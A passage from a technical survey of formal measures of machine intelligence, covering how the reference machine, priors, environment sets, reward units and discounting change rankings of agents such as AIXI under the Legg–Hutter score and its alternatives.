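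Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same. Their other construction is harder to dismiss.

### The dogmatic prior

Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and let $\xi$ be the universal lottery over environments from the previous section. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first departure from $\pi$ it gives no reward ever again, an outcome they call hell. For a small number $\varepsilon$ they then mix the two:

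$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal distribution. If AIXI uses this distribution and has followed $\pi$ so far, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave its history the same probability, so Bayes' rule has not changed their relative weights. The probability of $\nu$ is still $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If AIXI continues with $\pi$, it expects the reward $\pi$ would get under $\xi$. If it departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal choice whenever its expected reward is more than $\varepsilon$.

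Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and let $\pi$ be "always guess one" in the game with bent coins. After fifty rounds, AIXI has ample evidence that two heads are the most common result. It expects to win about 0.32 of the remaining rewards if it keeps guessing "one", while guessing "two" would actually win 0.64. But it assigns a probability of 0.99 to a world in which the first different guess ends all rewards, so it values that guess at less than 0.01. It therefore keeps guessing "one" and never learns that a different guess would not end the rewards. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because the expectation of losing all future reward ("hell") can keep AIXI following any policy.

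The same construction can keep AIXI playing a slot machine with a low but nonzero payout. In a bit-prediction task, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets half right. But AIXI does succeed at predicting bits if it cares only about the next reward, because threats about later rounds then don't affect its choices. A Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead also approaches the best possible performance in a class of environments where it can always return to any state, which excludes environments with an inescapable hell.

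### From the bottom of the scale to the top

An agent that is optimal under a suitable dogmatic prior has almost the same value as $\pi$ in every environment, so one can build an AIXI that scores about as badly as any computable agent. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that minimises reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". No program can compute all of that agent's behaviour, but a program can store its first thousand actions in a table, and with discounting the later rounds hardly matter. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that table therefore scores close to the minimum on the original machine.

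The opposite case, in which the agent stays the same and only the metric changes, is more worrying for someone who judges metrics. Suppose that AIXI, built for an ordinary machine $U$, begins with the action "up", and that an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is "up" and 1 forever if it is "down". A new machine $U'$ reads the first seven bits of its input. If all seven are 0, it runs the rest as a program for $U$. Otherwise, it runs this environment.

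Random bits begin with seven zeros one time in 128, so the new distribution gives 127/128 of its weight to heaven and hell and 1/128 to the environments from $U$. AIXI scores 0 in heaven and hell and at most 1 in the others, so its overall score is at most 1/128, which is below 0.01. Any agent that begins with "down" scores at least 127/128, or more than 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. Seven bits are enough because $-\log_2 0.01$ is about 6.6. Weights based only on the shortest program give the same order. A single 1 is a complete program for heaven and hell on $U'$, so AIXI would score at most 1/128 and its rival at least 1/2.

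Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any margin, there is a reference machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Sterkenburg similarly observes that for any computable prediction method, there is a choice of universal machine and finite limits on computation under which the method counts as an approximation of the ideal predictor.

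Each reference machine has its own AIXI, which scores highest only when the metric uses the same machine. Genewein and colleagues present AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score. This is correct once a machine has been fixed, but we can infer little from the bound on one machine about the same agent's score on another. A seller of agents can make almost any product win by choosing the machine after seeing the competition. An honest evaluator who chooses it in advance avoids this fraud, but the choice is still arbitrary.

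### Dominance cannot settle the matter

Pareto optimality compares agents without weighting the environments, but it cannot rank them because, as the previous section showed, every agent is Pareto optimal. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's proof that AIXI meets this condition on every reference machine therefore does not show that AIXI is better than any other agent.

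The proof uses environments that give full reward for one agent's action at the point where two agents first differ, and no reward for the other's. Leike and Hutter call each one a "buddy environment" of the agent it rewards. A buddy environment is computable even if the agent's policy is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result still holds when only finite-state environments are allowed. Every comparison therefore depends on the weights, and an agent scores well on a reference machine where the programs for its buddy environments are short and those for its rivals' are long.

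### Asking for short translations

An evaluator might accept only machines that can imitate an agreed standard machine with a short interpreter, and that the standard machine can imitate with an equally short one. This excludes the machine that treats all agents alike, at least for long lifetimes, because that machine needs $m$ bits to run an ordinary machine's programs when the agent lives for $m$ rounds. For an agent that lives for 100 rounds, it needs 100 bits.

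The demand has little effect on the other bad machines. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, they can run the ordinary machine after about 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and $\varepsilon$. That takes many bits if the policy is complicated, but "do nothing" is a very short program. For heaven and hell, the interpreter only has to specify one action and what follows it. A limit of hundreds of bits, which Kolmogorov thought reasonable, would admit machines that put AIXI at the bottom. A limit of one or two bits would exclude most machines that anyone might propose, and even one bit can reverse the ranking of the specialist and the generalist. Leike and Hutter also object that the rule compares every machine with a standard, which somebody still has to choose.

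### Looking for a natural machine

Müller's two machines suggest a way to find a standard. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs only one extra bit to imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs the whole million-bit string to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that other machines need many bits to imitate.

Müller turns this idea into a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits as input. After reading some of these bits, the machine behaves like a different universal machine, and the walk moves to that one. If the long-run share of time the walk spent at each machine were fixed, regardless of where it started, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. One could then average over all machines instead of choosing one.

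Müller proved that no such shares exist. The proof constructs a chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ in which $M_i$ leads to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. The chance of moving along the whole chain without ever leaving it is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} \cdots \approx 0.29 ,$$

so the walk can drift away and never return. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, since each machine uses most of its inputs to imitate a slightly modified copy of itself.

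Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but nothing singles out one of these sets. Relabelling all the outputs of one set by a fixed computable rule gives another set that also works. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. A physicist can describe its state with the positions first or the velocities first, and the two descriptions may have different complexities although the gas is the same. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. The theorems cover only this one construction, so they don't prove the general conclusion, but nobody has yet found a way to remove the constants.

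In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) averages the universal distributions of all universal machines, weighting them by a second prior over the machines. The result is always the universal distribution of some machine. Conversely, every universal machine's distribution, including a bad machine's, is such an average for some second prior. Averaging therefore only replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of second prior.

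Hutter and a co-author had earlier tried to make the choice of machine easier to defend. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that a universal machine's behaviour depends only on how its input encodes the machines it imitates. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing an encoding, and it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural. Müller's example of the gas suggests that people would still disagree, but about the encoding. Sterkenburg doubts that such arguments can stay neutral, because arguing for a particular machine looks very much like arguing for particular assumptions about the world.

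Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that conclusion and measure program length from an "information vantage point" instead of seeking absolute simplicity. This vantage point is a universal machine with access to everything the user already knows. A program that prints *Hamlet* is long if it has to spell out the text, but short on a computer that can download it. People can agree on a basic machine as a convention, and each can add interpreters for other languages to their own store of information. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do much better than the ideal one from this vantage point only if its code contains extra information about the data.

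This is a good answer for prediction, but the proof assumes a learner that sees every symbol of the sequence, so it guarantees nothing for an agent whose actions determine what it sees. The approach also appeals to someone choosing an agent, because the weights would reflect what that person knows, as expected utility requires. But two people with different information would get different rankings, so the metric would no longer provide a common scale. Someone who finds no machine convincing can also replace the universal distribution with a narrower set of environments, or change the formula. Kosoy changed the formula in a later measure, goal-directed intelligence, which Kosoy claims is independent of the machine.

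### Conditioning on what we already know

In the comments on *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy argues that the choice of reference machine matters less once the distribution has been updated on enough evidence. Kosoy's metric starts from a model of the world and uses the universal distribution only for what the model doesn't specify. In effect, this updates the distribution on a period in which the world behaved as the model predicts. The more complex the model, the more the update shifts weight towards long programs, where a constant number of bits makes less difference. Kosoy recommends putting as much knowledge as possible into the model and using the simplest reference machine, preferably the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computable functions.

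Evidence can quickly outweigh ordinary disagreements between reference machines. Suppose that, relative to the program for fair coins, the program for bent coins is 7 bits longer on one machine than on another. If the coins are bent, each round provides on average about 0.56 bits of evidence that they are. After about 13 rounds the evidence has typically made up for the 7 bits, and after a hundred rounds the evaluator's choice of machine hardly matters.

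Updating on past observations cannot distinguish between worlds that differ only in what happens after an action nobody has yet taken. Suppose one world always follows known physics, and another follows it until a new agent does something unusual, then stops all rewards. Both produce the same record so far, so updating on that record leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, however long the record or detailed the model. This is why the weight of hell stayed at 0.99 in the coin game after fifty rounds.

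Kosoy's second recommendation, to use a simple machine, protects the evaluator here. On such a machine, the exception should need a longer program than the rule, as in the example of the banknotes and the gun. This expectation is reasonable, but it relies on our own sense of which machines are simple. Kosoy acknowledges this and justifies the recommendation by assuming that our intuitive grasp of simplicity is approximately correct.

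### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failures to stopping exploration too soon. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the resulting failure to converge among AIXI's weaknesses.

One remedy is to add exploration that the prior cannot prevent. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value approaches zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. But BayesExp has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which would make it a poor choice for controlling a robot in a chemical plant. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best result still possible from its current situation. An agent stuck in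 an inescapable trap with almost no reward therefore satisfies it, since no other action would do better.

Adding exploration to an agent also leaves the metric unchanged. On the machine with heaven and hell, the first action decides nearly the whole score, so an agent that explores from the second round onwards gains nothing from it. The evaluator's choice of machine still determines whether BayesExp ranks above or below "do nothing".

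### The interpreter between mind and world

*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) makes a more philosophical version of the objection. Let $f_1$ be the agent's mind, written as a program, $f_2$ the machine that interprets it, and $f_3$ the body and surroundings where it must succeed. A metric measures the performance of the whole, $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. The same program may act cleverly under one interpreter and foolishly under another, so a score for $f_1$ alone is subjective. Bennett argues that if AIXI runs on one machine and the score uses another, the agent in effect interacts with one reality while a different one determines its success.

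This objection combines the choice of interpreter for the agent with the choice of machine that weights the environments, but an evaluator can separate them. A policy is a rule from histories to actions, so it already includes the interpreter and corresponds to $f_2(f_1)$. Someone comparing two finished robots can observe their behaviour without knowing which machine either uses inside. The choice of machine that weights the environments is still arbitrary, and the example of heaven and hell depends only on that choice. Bennett's point has more force when the evaluator is scoring a program that might later run on different hardware.

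Bennett proposes to remove the interpreter by treating the mind as part of the world. The universe is then the only machine, and mind, body and surroundings are all software that runs on it. Bennett favours "weak" rules over short programs, where the weakest rules are those that are enough to complete the most tasks. If a finite list of basic statements describes all the tasks, a computer can count the tasks, and the measure becomes computable. However, the count depends on the list. If physics determined the list, the result would be as objective as Bennett hopes, but an evaluator who has to write it by hand faces much the same choice as one picking a reference machine.

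## Choosing a narrower set of environments

An evaluator who finds no reference machine convincing cannot get a useful metric by giving every environment the same weight. Equal weights are only possible for a finite set of environments, and even then they give every agent the same score.

### What happens without any preference

Consider a game of two rounds, with two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. A table can describe any such environment by listing a reward for each of the two possible first actions and for each of the four possible pairs of actions. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to fill in the six entries. Suppose all 64 tables are equally likely. Whatever the agent does first, it earns 1 in 32 of them. Its second reward comes from a different entry, and of the 32 tables that agree with the first reward, exactly 16 have a 1 there. The first reward is therefore no guide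 to the second, and an agent that repeats successful actions does no better than one that always plays 0. In a game of $T$ rounds, too, the agent never meets the same entry twice, so for every agent

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{T}{2}.$$

Equal weights alone don't produce this result. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the current action, so that a table has two entries and there are four equally likely tables. An agent that always plays 0 still has an expected total reward of $T/2$. Another agent starts with 0 and switches permanently to 1 if 0 gives no reward. It gets $T$ in the two tables where 0 is rewarded, $T-1$ in the table where only 1 is rewarded, and nothing in the last. Its average is $(3T-1)/4$, which is 74.75 over a hundred rounds, compared with 50 for the first agent. The second agent does better because each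 action's reward stays the same from round to round, so past rewards predict later ones.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved the general result for environments that are finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and may change state after each action. The proof assumes that no machine ever returns to an earlier state. For any state, action and pair of possible rewards, every machine that gives the first reward for that action in that state has a partner that gives the second reward and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell the partners apart before it takes that action in that state, which it can do at most once. Each reward is therefore equally common at every step, so every agent's score is the plain average of the possible rewards.

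Hibbard argues that our universe satisfies this assumption, although it sounds artificial. By one estimate the universe holds at most $10^{90}$ bits, which makes it a finite-state machine, and the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating a state exactly. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to favour environments whose past helps an agent predict their future. The evaluator therefore has to choose a bias towards some environments.

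Hibbard chose to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that similar actions usually have similar effects, as they do in physics. A lower limit on program length stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score. An upper limit keeps the set finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer. The choice of language and limits still affects the ranking considerably.

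### How much the simple environments count

The universal distribution favours predictable environments, and a common complaint is that it also favours trivial ones. Because the weights have a finite sum, an agent's performance in environments below some level of complexity determines nearly all of its score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* puts that level near 100 bits, but whether this is right depends on how the reference machine recognises the end of a program.

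Suppose every program begins with the length of its main part, and every program counts separately. If encoding a length of $n$ bits takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, the programs whose main part has 128 bits or more together have 1/128 of the total weight. With a more compact code, which takes about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, they have 1/8. An eighth of the weight can determine which of two agents scores higher if they do about equally well in the simple environments, but it probably can't make up for clearly worse performance there.

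Clever agents may well do worse than simpler ones on simple tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) point out in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that a very simple program can outperform the smartest human at many such tasks. The random agent, which beat the one-step learner at both alternation and the slide, is an example of a simple program outperforming a cleverer agent.

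Hibbard adds that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers. When an agent looks for a program that explains its observations, a shorter program is a better answer. In an intelligence measure, the programs are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard mentions in the shorter conference version of the paper that reviewers discouraged this point. But the argument for the weights does have a gap here, because a good reason for an agent to prefer simple hypotheses is not automatically a reason for an evaluator to set simple tests.

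The conference version also defends simplicity. Agents can learn the behaviour of short programs more easily, so weighting by program length is one way to escape the no-free-lunch result. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) goes further and argues that laws govern the world. A program that reproduces many observations becomes shorter if it states their common logic once, so an agent that searches for short programs is in effect searching for scientific laws.

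This partly answers Dominitz and Manski, who reject Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. They argue that simplicity and complexity coexist, since particles combine into molecules and planets, and people into families and nations. But an intricate world can have a short program if a few rules generate it. Their objection is stronger for the particular place where an agent will work. The program for one hospital has to specify its patients, staff and equipment as well as the laws of physics, so the universal distribution gives that hospital negligible weight. The appeal to laws is a better argument for conditioning the distribution on known physics, as Kosoy does, than for weighting every environment by the length of its complete program.

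A broad set of environments is also hard to cheat. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that no single deterministic environment can serve as a measure of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that earns the same total reward in that environment by playing back the first agent's actions from a list, ignoring all observations and rewards. A developer who knows a short list of test environments can store good actions for each in much the same way, and this becomes easier as the set gets narrower.

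### Letting the user supply the weights

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, keeps the weighted sum but leaves the weights open. The "pragmatic general intelligence" of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_g(T)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T},$$

where $\nu$ gives the weight of each environment $\mu$, $\gamma$ the weight of each goal $g$ in that environment, and $\tau_g$ the weight of each span of time $T$ over which someone might pursue the goal. $V$ measures how well the agent achieves the goal in that time. A second version also takes account of the computing resources that the agent uses.

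The separate weights for goals correct a weakness of the Legg–Hutter score, which gives almost equal weight to winning and losing at chess. Suppose an agent that always plays to win wins 90% of its games against a certain opponent, and so achieves the goal of losing in the other 10%. If the two goals have equal weight, the agent scores 0.5, the same as a player who wins half the time. If winning has a weight of 0.99 and losing 0.01, the agent scores 0.892.

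If users choose weights that reflect their actual beliefs and goals, the formula gives each agent's expected utility, which is what they need to choose between agents. Hibbard illustrates why this matters with a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one operated by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of the Earth do better here. But a seller can also choose the weights, and can rank either the specialist or the generalist first by setting the weight on A above or below 3/7. The formula doesn't prevent this, but its weights are at least explicit, while those of a reference machine are implicit in the lengths of programs.

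Goertzel also proposes a measure of how general an agent is. The version in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) multiplies the weight of each combination of environment, goal and time span by how well the agent copes with it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent's breadth is the entropy of this distribution, which is highest when the agent's successes are spread evenly. If A, B and C have equal weights and coping is measured by value, the specialist's breadth is 1.20 bits and the generalist's is 1.58. Breadth therefore distinguishes narrow agents from general ones, but it can't replace the score, because an agent that scored 0.1 in all three environments would also have a breadth of 1.58 bits.

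### Levels in place of weights

Intelligence can also be measured by how difficult the environments can get before the agent fails. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) defines such a measure using a single game. In each round the agent and the environment both choose a bit, and the agent wins if the bits match. The environment can base its choice on the agent's earlier choices. An agent passes an environment if it wins every round from some point on. Level $m$ contains all environments with at most $m$ internal states, and the agent's intelligence is the highest level on which it passes every environment.

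Level 1 contains four environments. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one repeats the agent's last bit and one plays the opposite of the agent's last bit. An agent that copies the environment's last bit passes the first three. It wins only every other round against the fourth, so its intelligence is 0, no higher than that of an agent that always plays 0. To pass a given level, an agent can list all the environments on it, cross out each one that predicts a wrong bit, and play the bit predicted by the first one left, which eventually leads it to stop making mistakes.

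Only the agent's long-run behaviour counts towards its level, so learning slowly does not lower it. Hibbard therefore adds a second number, the round after which the agent makes no more mistakes in any environment on its level. For each level there is an agent that can pass it, so attainable levels have no upper limit, but no agent with finitely many states can pass them all.

This approach needs no weights, but the evaluator has to order the environments and set a pass mark. Suppose A, B and C are three steps of increasing difficulty. With a pass mark of 0.4, the specialist passes only step 1 and the generalist passes all three. With a pass mark of 0.6, the specialist still passes step 1, but the generalist fails there. If B comes first, the specialist fails at step 1 under either mark. Hibbard's finite game removes most of this freedom because the number of states fixes the order and the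 pass mark is a perfect score. However, the game tests only prediction against an opponent. Another version ranks environments by their computing time and relies on a list of functions that Hibbard orders by hand.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention a softer rule, under which an agent's intelligence is the highest complexity at which it still does significantly better than chance. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) also measures success over regions of increasing complexity, but this yields only a partial order, so some pairs of agents remain unranked.

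### Environments with other agents in them

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also object that, under the universal distribution, the probability that an environment contains other agents is almost zero on most reference machines. A test that used this distribution would therefore hardly measure how well agents deal with one another. They cite a comparison of chimpanzees with human children, which found that the two had similar abilities in dealing with space, quantities and causes, but that the children were better at dealing with others.

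Their "Darwin–Wallace distribution" gives more weight to environments with capable inhabitants. The process starts with an environment $\mu$ and $m$ agents, all drawn from universal distributions. The agents have identical bodies, so only their behaviour matters. At each step, an agent whose average reward so far is $R$, on a scale from −1 to 1, dies with probability

$$d = \frac{\delta\,(1-R)}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

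and a new agent takes its place. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an agent with an average reward of 0.8 has a 2% chance of dying at each step, and one with −0.8 has a 10% chance. From time to time a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours adaptable agents over those that suit one environment. If $q_i(\pi)$ is the probability of finding agent $\pi$ after $i$ steps, the weight of an environment together with its inhabitants is

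$$p_i(\mu, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m) = 2^{-K(\mu)} \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(\pi_j).$$

The definition allows replacements to be drawn from either the universal distribution or the current distribution of agents. In the example, the chance of dying always lies between 1% and 11%, so no type of agent lasts more than 11 times as long as another on average. If replacements come from the universal distribution, selection can therefore increase one type's share relative to another's by a factor of at most 11, which is equivalent to shortening its program by less than four bits. Simple agents would still fill nearly every environment. If replacements come from the current distribution, successful types can keep multiplying, and the inhabitants may become as sophisticated as intended.

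Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that their definition has infinitely many versions and that nobody can compute it, so they suggest building practical tests in stages. Evaluators place a first generation of agents in shared environments, keep those with the highest average rewards, add newcomers, and test the next generation among the survivors. Such a test can still measure agents that exceed human ability because the competition improves along with the candidates. But the first generation and the rules for sharing rewards affect all later results. A candidate whose strength is cooperation may rank low if rewards are scarce, because the survivors will be good competitors, but might come first if everyone can share the rewards.

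### Games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, restrict the environments to games, in a broad sense of the word. A game is any system of rules with a measurable outcome that the agent's actions can affect. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu),$$

where $l(\mu)$ is the length of the game's description and $\tau(\mu)$ is the expected time it takes to compute one episode. If the logarithm has base 2, doubling the running time lowers a game's weight as much as one more bit of description. A 100-bit game that takes 1,024 steps therefore has the same weight as a 110-bit game that takes one step. Since $l$ is the length of a given description and not of the shortest possible one, a computer can calculate this complexity. An evaluator can then estimate the score by drawing games at random, a method that researchers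 have also used in experiments with other kinds of environment.

People have invented many games and tuned them to be neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, so using games avoids much of the trouble with very short programs. Schaul and colleagues accept that restricting the environments to games biases the benchmark and makes it less general. They also recall that researchers once expected serious progress in chess to carry over to real-world problems, but it did not. A very large collection of games is less prone to this problem than a single game, but the games may still share features, such as clear rules and quick feedback, that nursing or diplomacy lacks.

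The design of the game description language has the most influence on the ranking. If the language has a built-in command for a grid with walls, mazes will have short descriptions and come up often, so an agent that is good at finding paths will rank higher. A game with a thousand equally short descriptions is also a thousand times as likely to come up as a game with only one description of that length, even though an agent would notice no difference between the thousand versions.

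### Choosing without weights

Dominitz and Manski would rather give up the weights than defend any of these distributions. Their procedure begins by discarding every option that another dominates by being at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. If $w(c,s)$ is the value of option $c$ in environment $s$, the chooser can then pick the option with the best worst case (maximin) or the one with the smallest maximum regret (minimax regret):

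$$\max_{c}\,\min_{s}\, w(c,s) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{c}\,\max_{s}\,\bigl[\max_{d} w(d,s) - w(c,s)\bigr].$$

Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same environment. As we saw at the start, maximin favours the generalist. Minimax regret favours the specialist, because its largest regret is 0.3 (in B and C), while the generalist's is 0.4 (in A). Manski has long argued for minimax regret, but Dominitz and Manski do not claim that decision theory makes either rule more intelligent than the other, or than a weighted average.

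Neither rule's result changes if someone counts B as two environments instead of one, an advantage over equal weights. But the regret rule has a defect as a metric that appears when a third agent becomes available.

| | A | B | C | Worst value | Largest regret, two agents | Largest regret, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
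| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – | 0.8 |

Adding the newcomer moves the generalist ahead of the specialist, even though the newcomer ranks last. An agent's largest regret therefore depends partly on which other agents are being compared. A seller could exploit this by adding a product that it doesn't intend anyone to buy.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* avoids the problem by treating the comparison as an election. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more in it, by any margin, and a fixed rule determines which groups of environments are large enough to win. The resulting ranking has no cycles, and adding a third agent doesn't change the order of the first two. However, if there are only finitely many environments, every rule of this kind lets a single environment decide every comparison. With infinitely many, better rules exist, but logicians have proved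 that nobody can write one down explicitly. The method is therefore useful for proving theorems but can't help someone choose between two agents.

Maximin and minimax regret also need a narrow set of environments. Over all computable environments, every agent has a worst case of zero, because some environments never give any reward. Any two agents that behave differently and never act at random also have buddy environments in which one gets full reward and the other gets none, so both have a maximum regret of 1.

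Dominitz and Manski accept that much depends on which environments are treated as possible, and they regard the ability to choose that set realistically as the core of intelligence. A set that is too small reflects unfounded certainty. If it contains only environment A, for example, the specialist seems to dominate the generalist. Making the set too large means ignoring credible information, and may leave options that the chooser could have ruled out. They offer no general test of what is realistic and leave that to the evidence in each case.

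Even in a realistic set of environments, the ranking can depend on arbitrary units of reward. Halving all rewards in A lowers the generalist's regret there from 0.4 to about 0.2. The specialist's largest regret is still 0.3, so the generalist now ranks first, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

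## Putting rewards on one scale

Halving the rewards in environment A changed the result under minimax regret, and rescaling rewards can also change the result under a weighted sum. With the original rewards and equal weights, the generalist leads the specialist by 0.50 to 0.43. Doubling the rewards in A changes the specialist's values to 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2 and the generalist's to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The specialist then leads by 0.73 to 0.67, although both agents behave as before.

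A line of algebra shows why. Let $V_i$ be an agent's value in environment $i$ and $w_i$ the weight of that environment. Multiplying every value there by a positive number $a_i$ and adding $b_i$ turns the agent's score into

$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i V_i + b_i) = \sum_i (w_i a_i)\,V_i + \sum_i w_i b_i .$$

The last term is the same for every agent, so moving the zero point doesn't change their order. The factor $a_i$ acts like a change of weight. Doubling the rewards in A has the same effect as raising A's weight from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowering the other two to 1/4. Choosing the weights carefully is therefore pointless if the units are arbitrary.

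Expected utility theory doesn't supply a unit for rewards, because it fixes a person's utilities only up to a positive factor and an added constant. This doesn't matter when a single utility function covers all the outcomes, because the same factor multiplies everything. But if three designers each write the rewards for a different environment, the three sets of rewards have unrelated factors.

A user can work out the ratios from their preferences. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and the user can choose either a certain improvement in B from 0.2 to 0.5 or a chance $p$ of an improvement in A from 0.5 to 0.9. If the user is indifferent when $p$ is 3/8, then 0.3 units in B are worth as much as 3/8 × 0.4 = 0.15 units in A, so a unit in A is worth two in B. If C's units are worth the same as B's, this user should choose the specialist.

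No user sets the units of reward for the Legg–Hutter score. Its cap of 1 on total reward restricts the units but doesn't fix them, because every environment has a counterpart with the same rules and half the rewards. The score counts both versions and gives more weight to the one with the shorter program. Program length depends on the reference machine, so the choice of machine affects the units as well as the weights.

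### How long to keep counting

Adding up rewards over time requires a similar exchange rate, between reward now and reward later. One of Legg and Hutter's two learners earns 0.9 in every step, while the other earns 0.2 per step for the first 80 steps and 1.0 per step after that. After $n$ steps, with $n$ at least 80, the quick learner has $0.9n$ and the slow one has $16 + (n - 80) = n - 64$. The quick learner is ahead until step 640, when the two are level, and the slow one is ahead from then on.

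Geometric discounting, the usual method, multiplies the weight by a fixed factor $\gamma$ at each step, so the steps after the 80th have a share $\gamma^{80}$ of the total weight. The slow learner's weighted average is then $0.2 + 0.8\gamma^{80}$, which passes 0.9 when $\gamma$ is about 0.9983, equivalent to a horizon of about 600 steps. The discount factor therefore determines which agent ranks higher, just as the number of steps did.

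| How rewards count | Quick learner, average | Slow learner, average |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps equally | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| First 1,000 steps equally | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic | 0.90 | 0.21 |

Legg and Hutter also considered quadratic discounting, which gives the reward in step $i$ a weight proportional to $1/i^2$ and has no discount factor to choose. About half of the weight that remains at step $k$ falls within the next $k$ steps, so an agent looks ahead roughly as many steps as it has already taken. They found this appealing because people seem to plan in a similar way. But a metric depends on the weights as seen from the first step. The first reward alone carries 61% of the weight, and the first 80 carry more than 99%, so the slow learner does no better than under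 a 20-step horizon.

They chose to cap total reward. An environment can then no longer give a reward of 0.9 at every step forever. It has to shrink its rewards over time, so each environment sets its own horizon. Two environments may have the same rules except that rewards shrink by a factor of 0.99 per step in one and 0.999 in the other. The quick learner does better in the first and the slow learner in the second. How much each environment counts toward the score then depends on how many bits it takes to write down its factor, which has nothing to do with how long anyone wants to use the agent.

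The cap also causes a practical problem because, as Shane Legg and Joel Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, there is no general way to tell whether a given program respects it. Geometric discounting would let a tester stop once the remaining rewards were too small to matter, but it puts most of its weight on the early steps, before the agent has learned much. Legg and Veness therefore limit each reward to a fixed range and count all rewards equally over trials of fixed length. The evaluator still has to choose the length, but can match it to the planned use. For example, someone who will replace an agent after 500 steps should prefer the quick learner, regardless of how the agents would perform at step 1,000.

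### Measuring from a baseline

Dividing each value by the best that any agent could achieve in that environment is an obvious way to cancel the units. It makes the zero point matter, however. If the best possible value in A is 1, the specialist and the generalist get 0.9 and 0.5, a gap of 0.4. Add 1 to every value and they get 1.9/2 and 1.5/2, a gap of only 0.2. Measuring from a baseline, such as the value of an agent that acts at random, removes both:

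$$\frac{V^{\pi}_{\mu} - V^{\text{random}}_{\mu}}{V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\text{random}}_{\mu}} ,$$

where $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the best achievable value in environment $\mu$. A random agent now scores 0 and a perfect one 1, and any factor or constant cancels.

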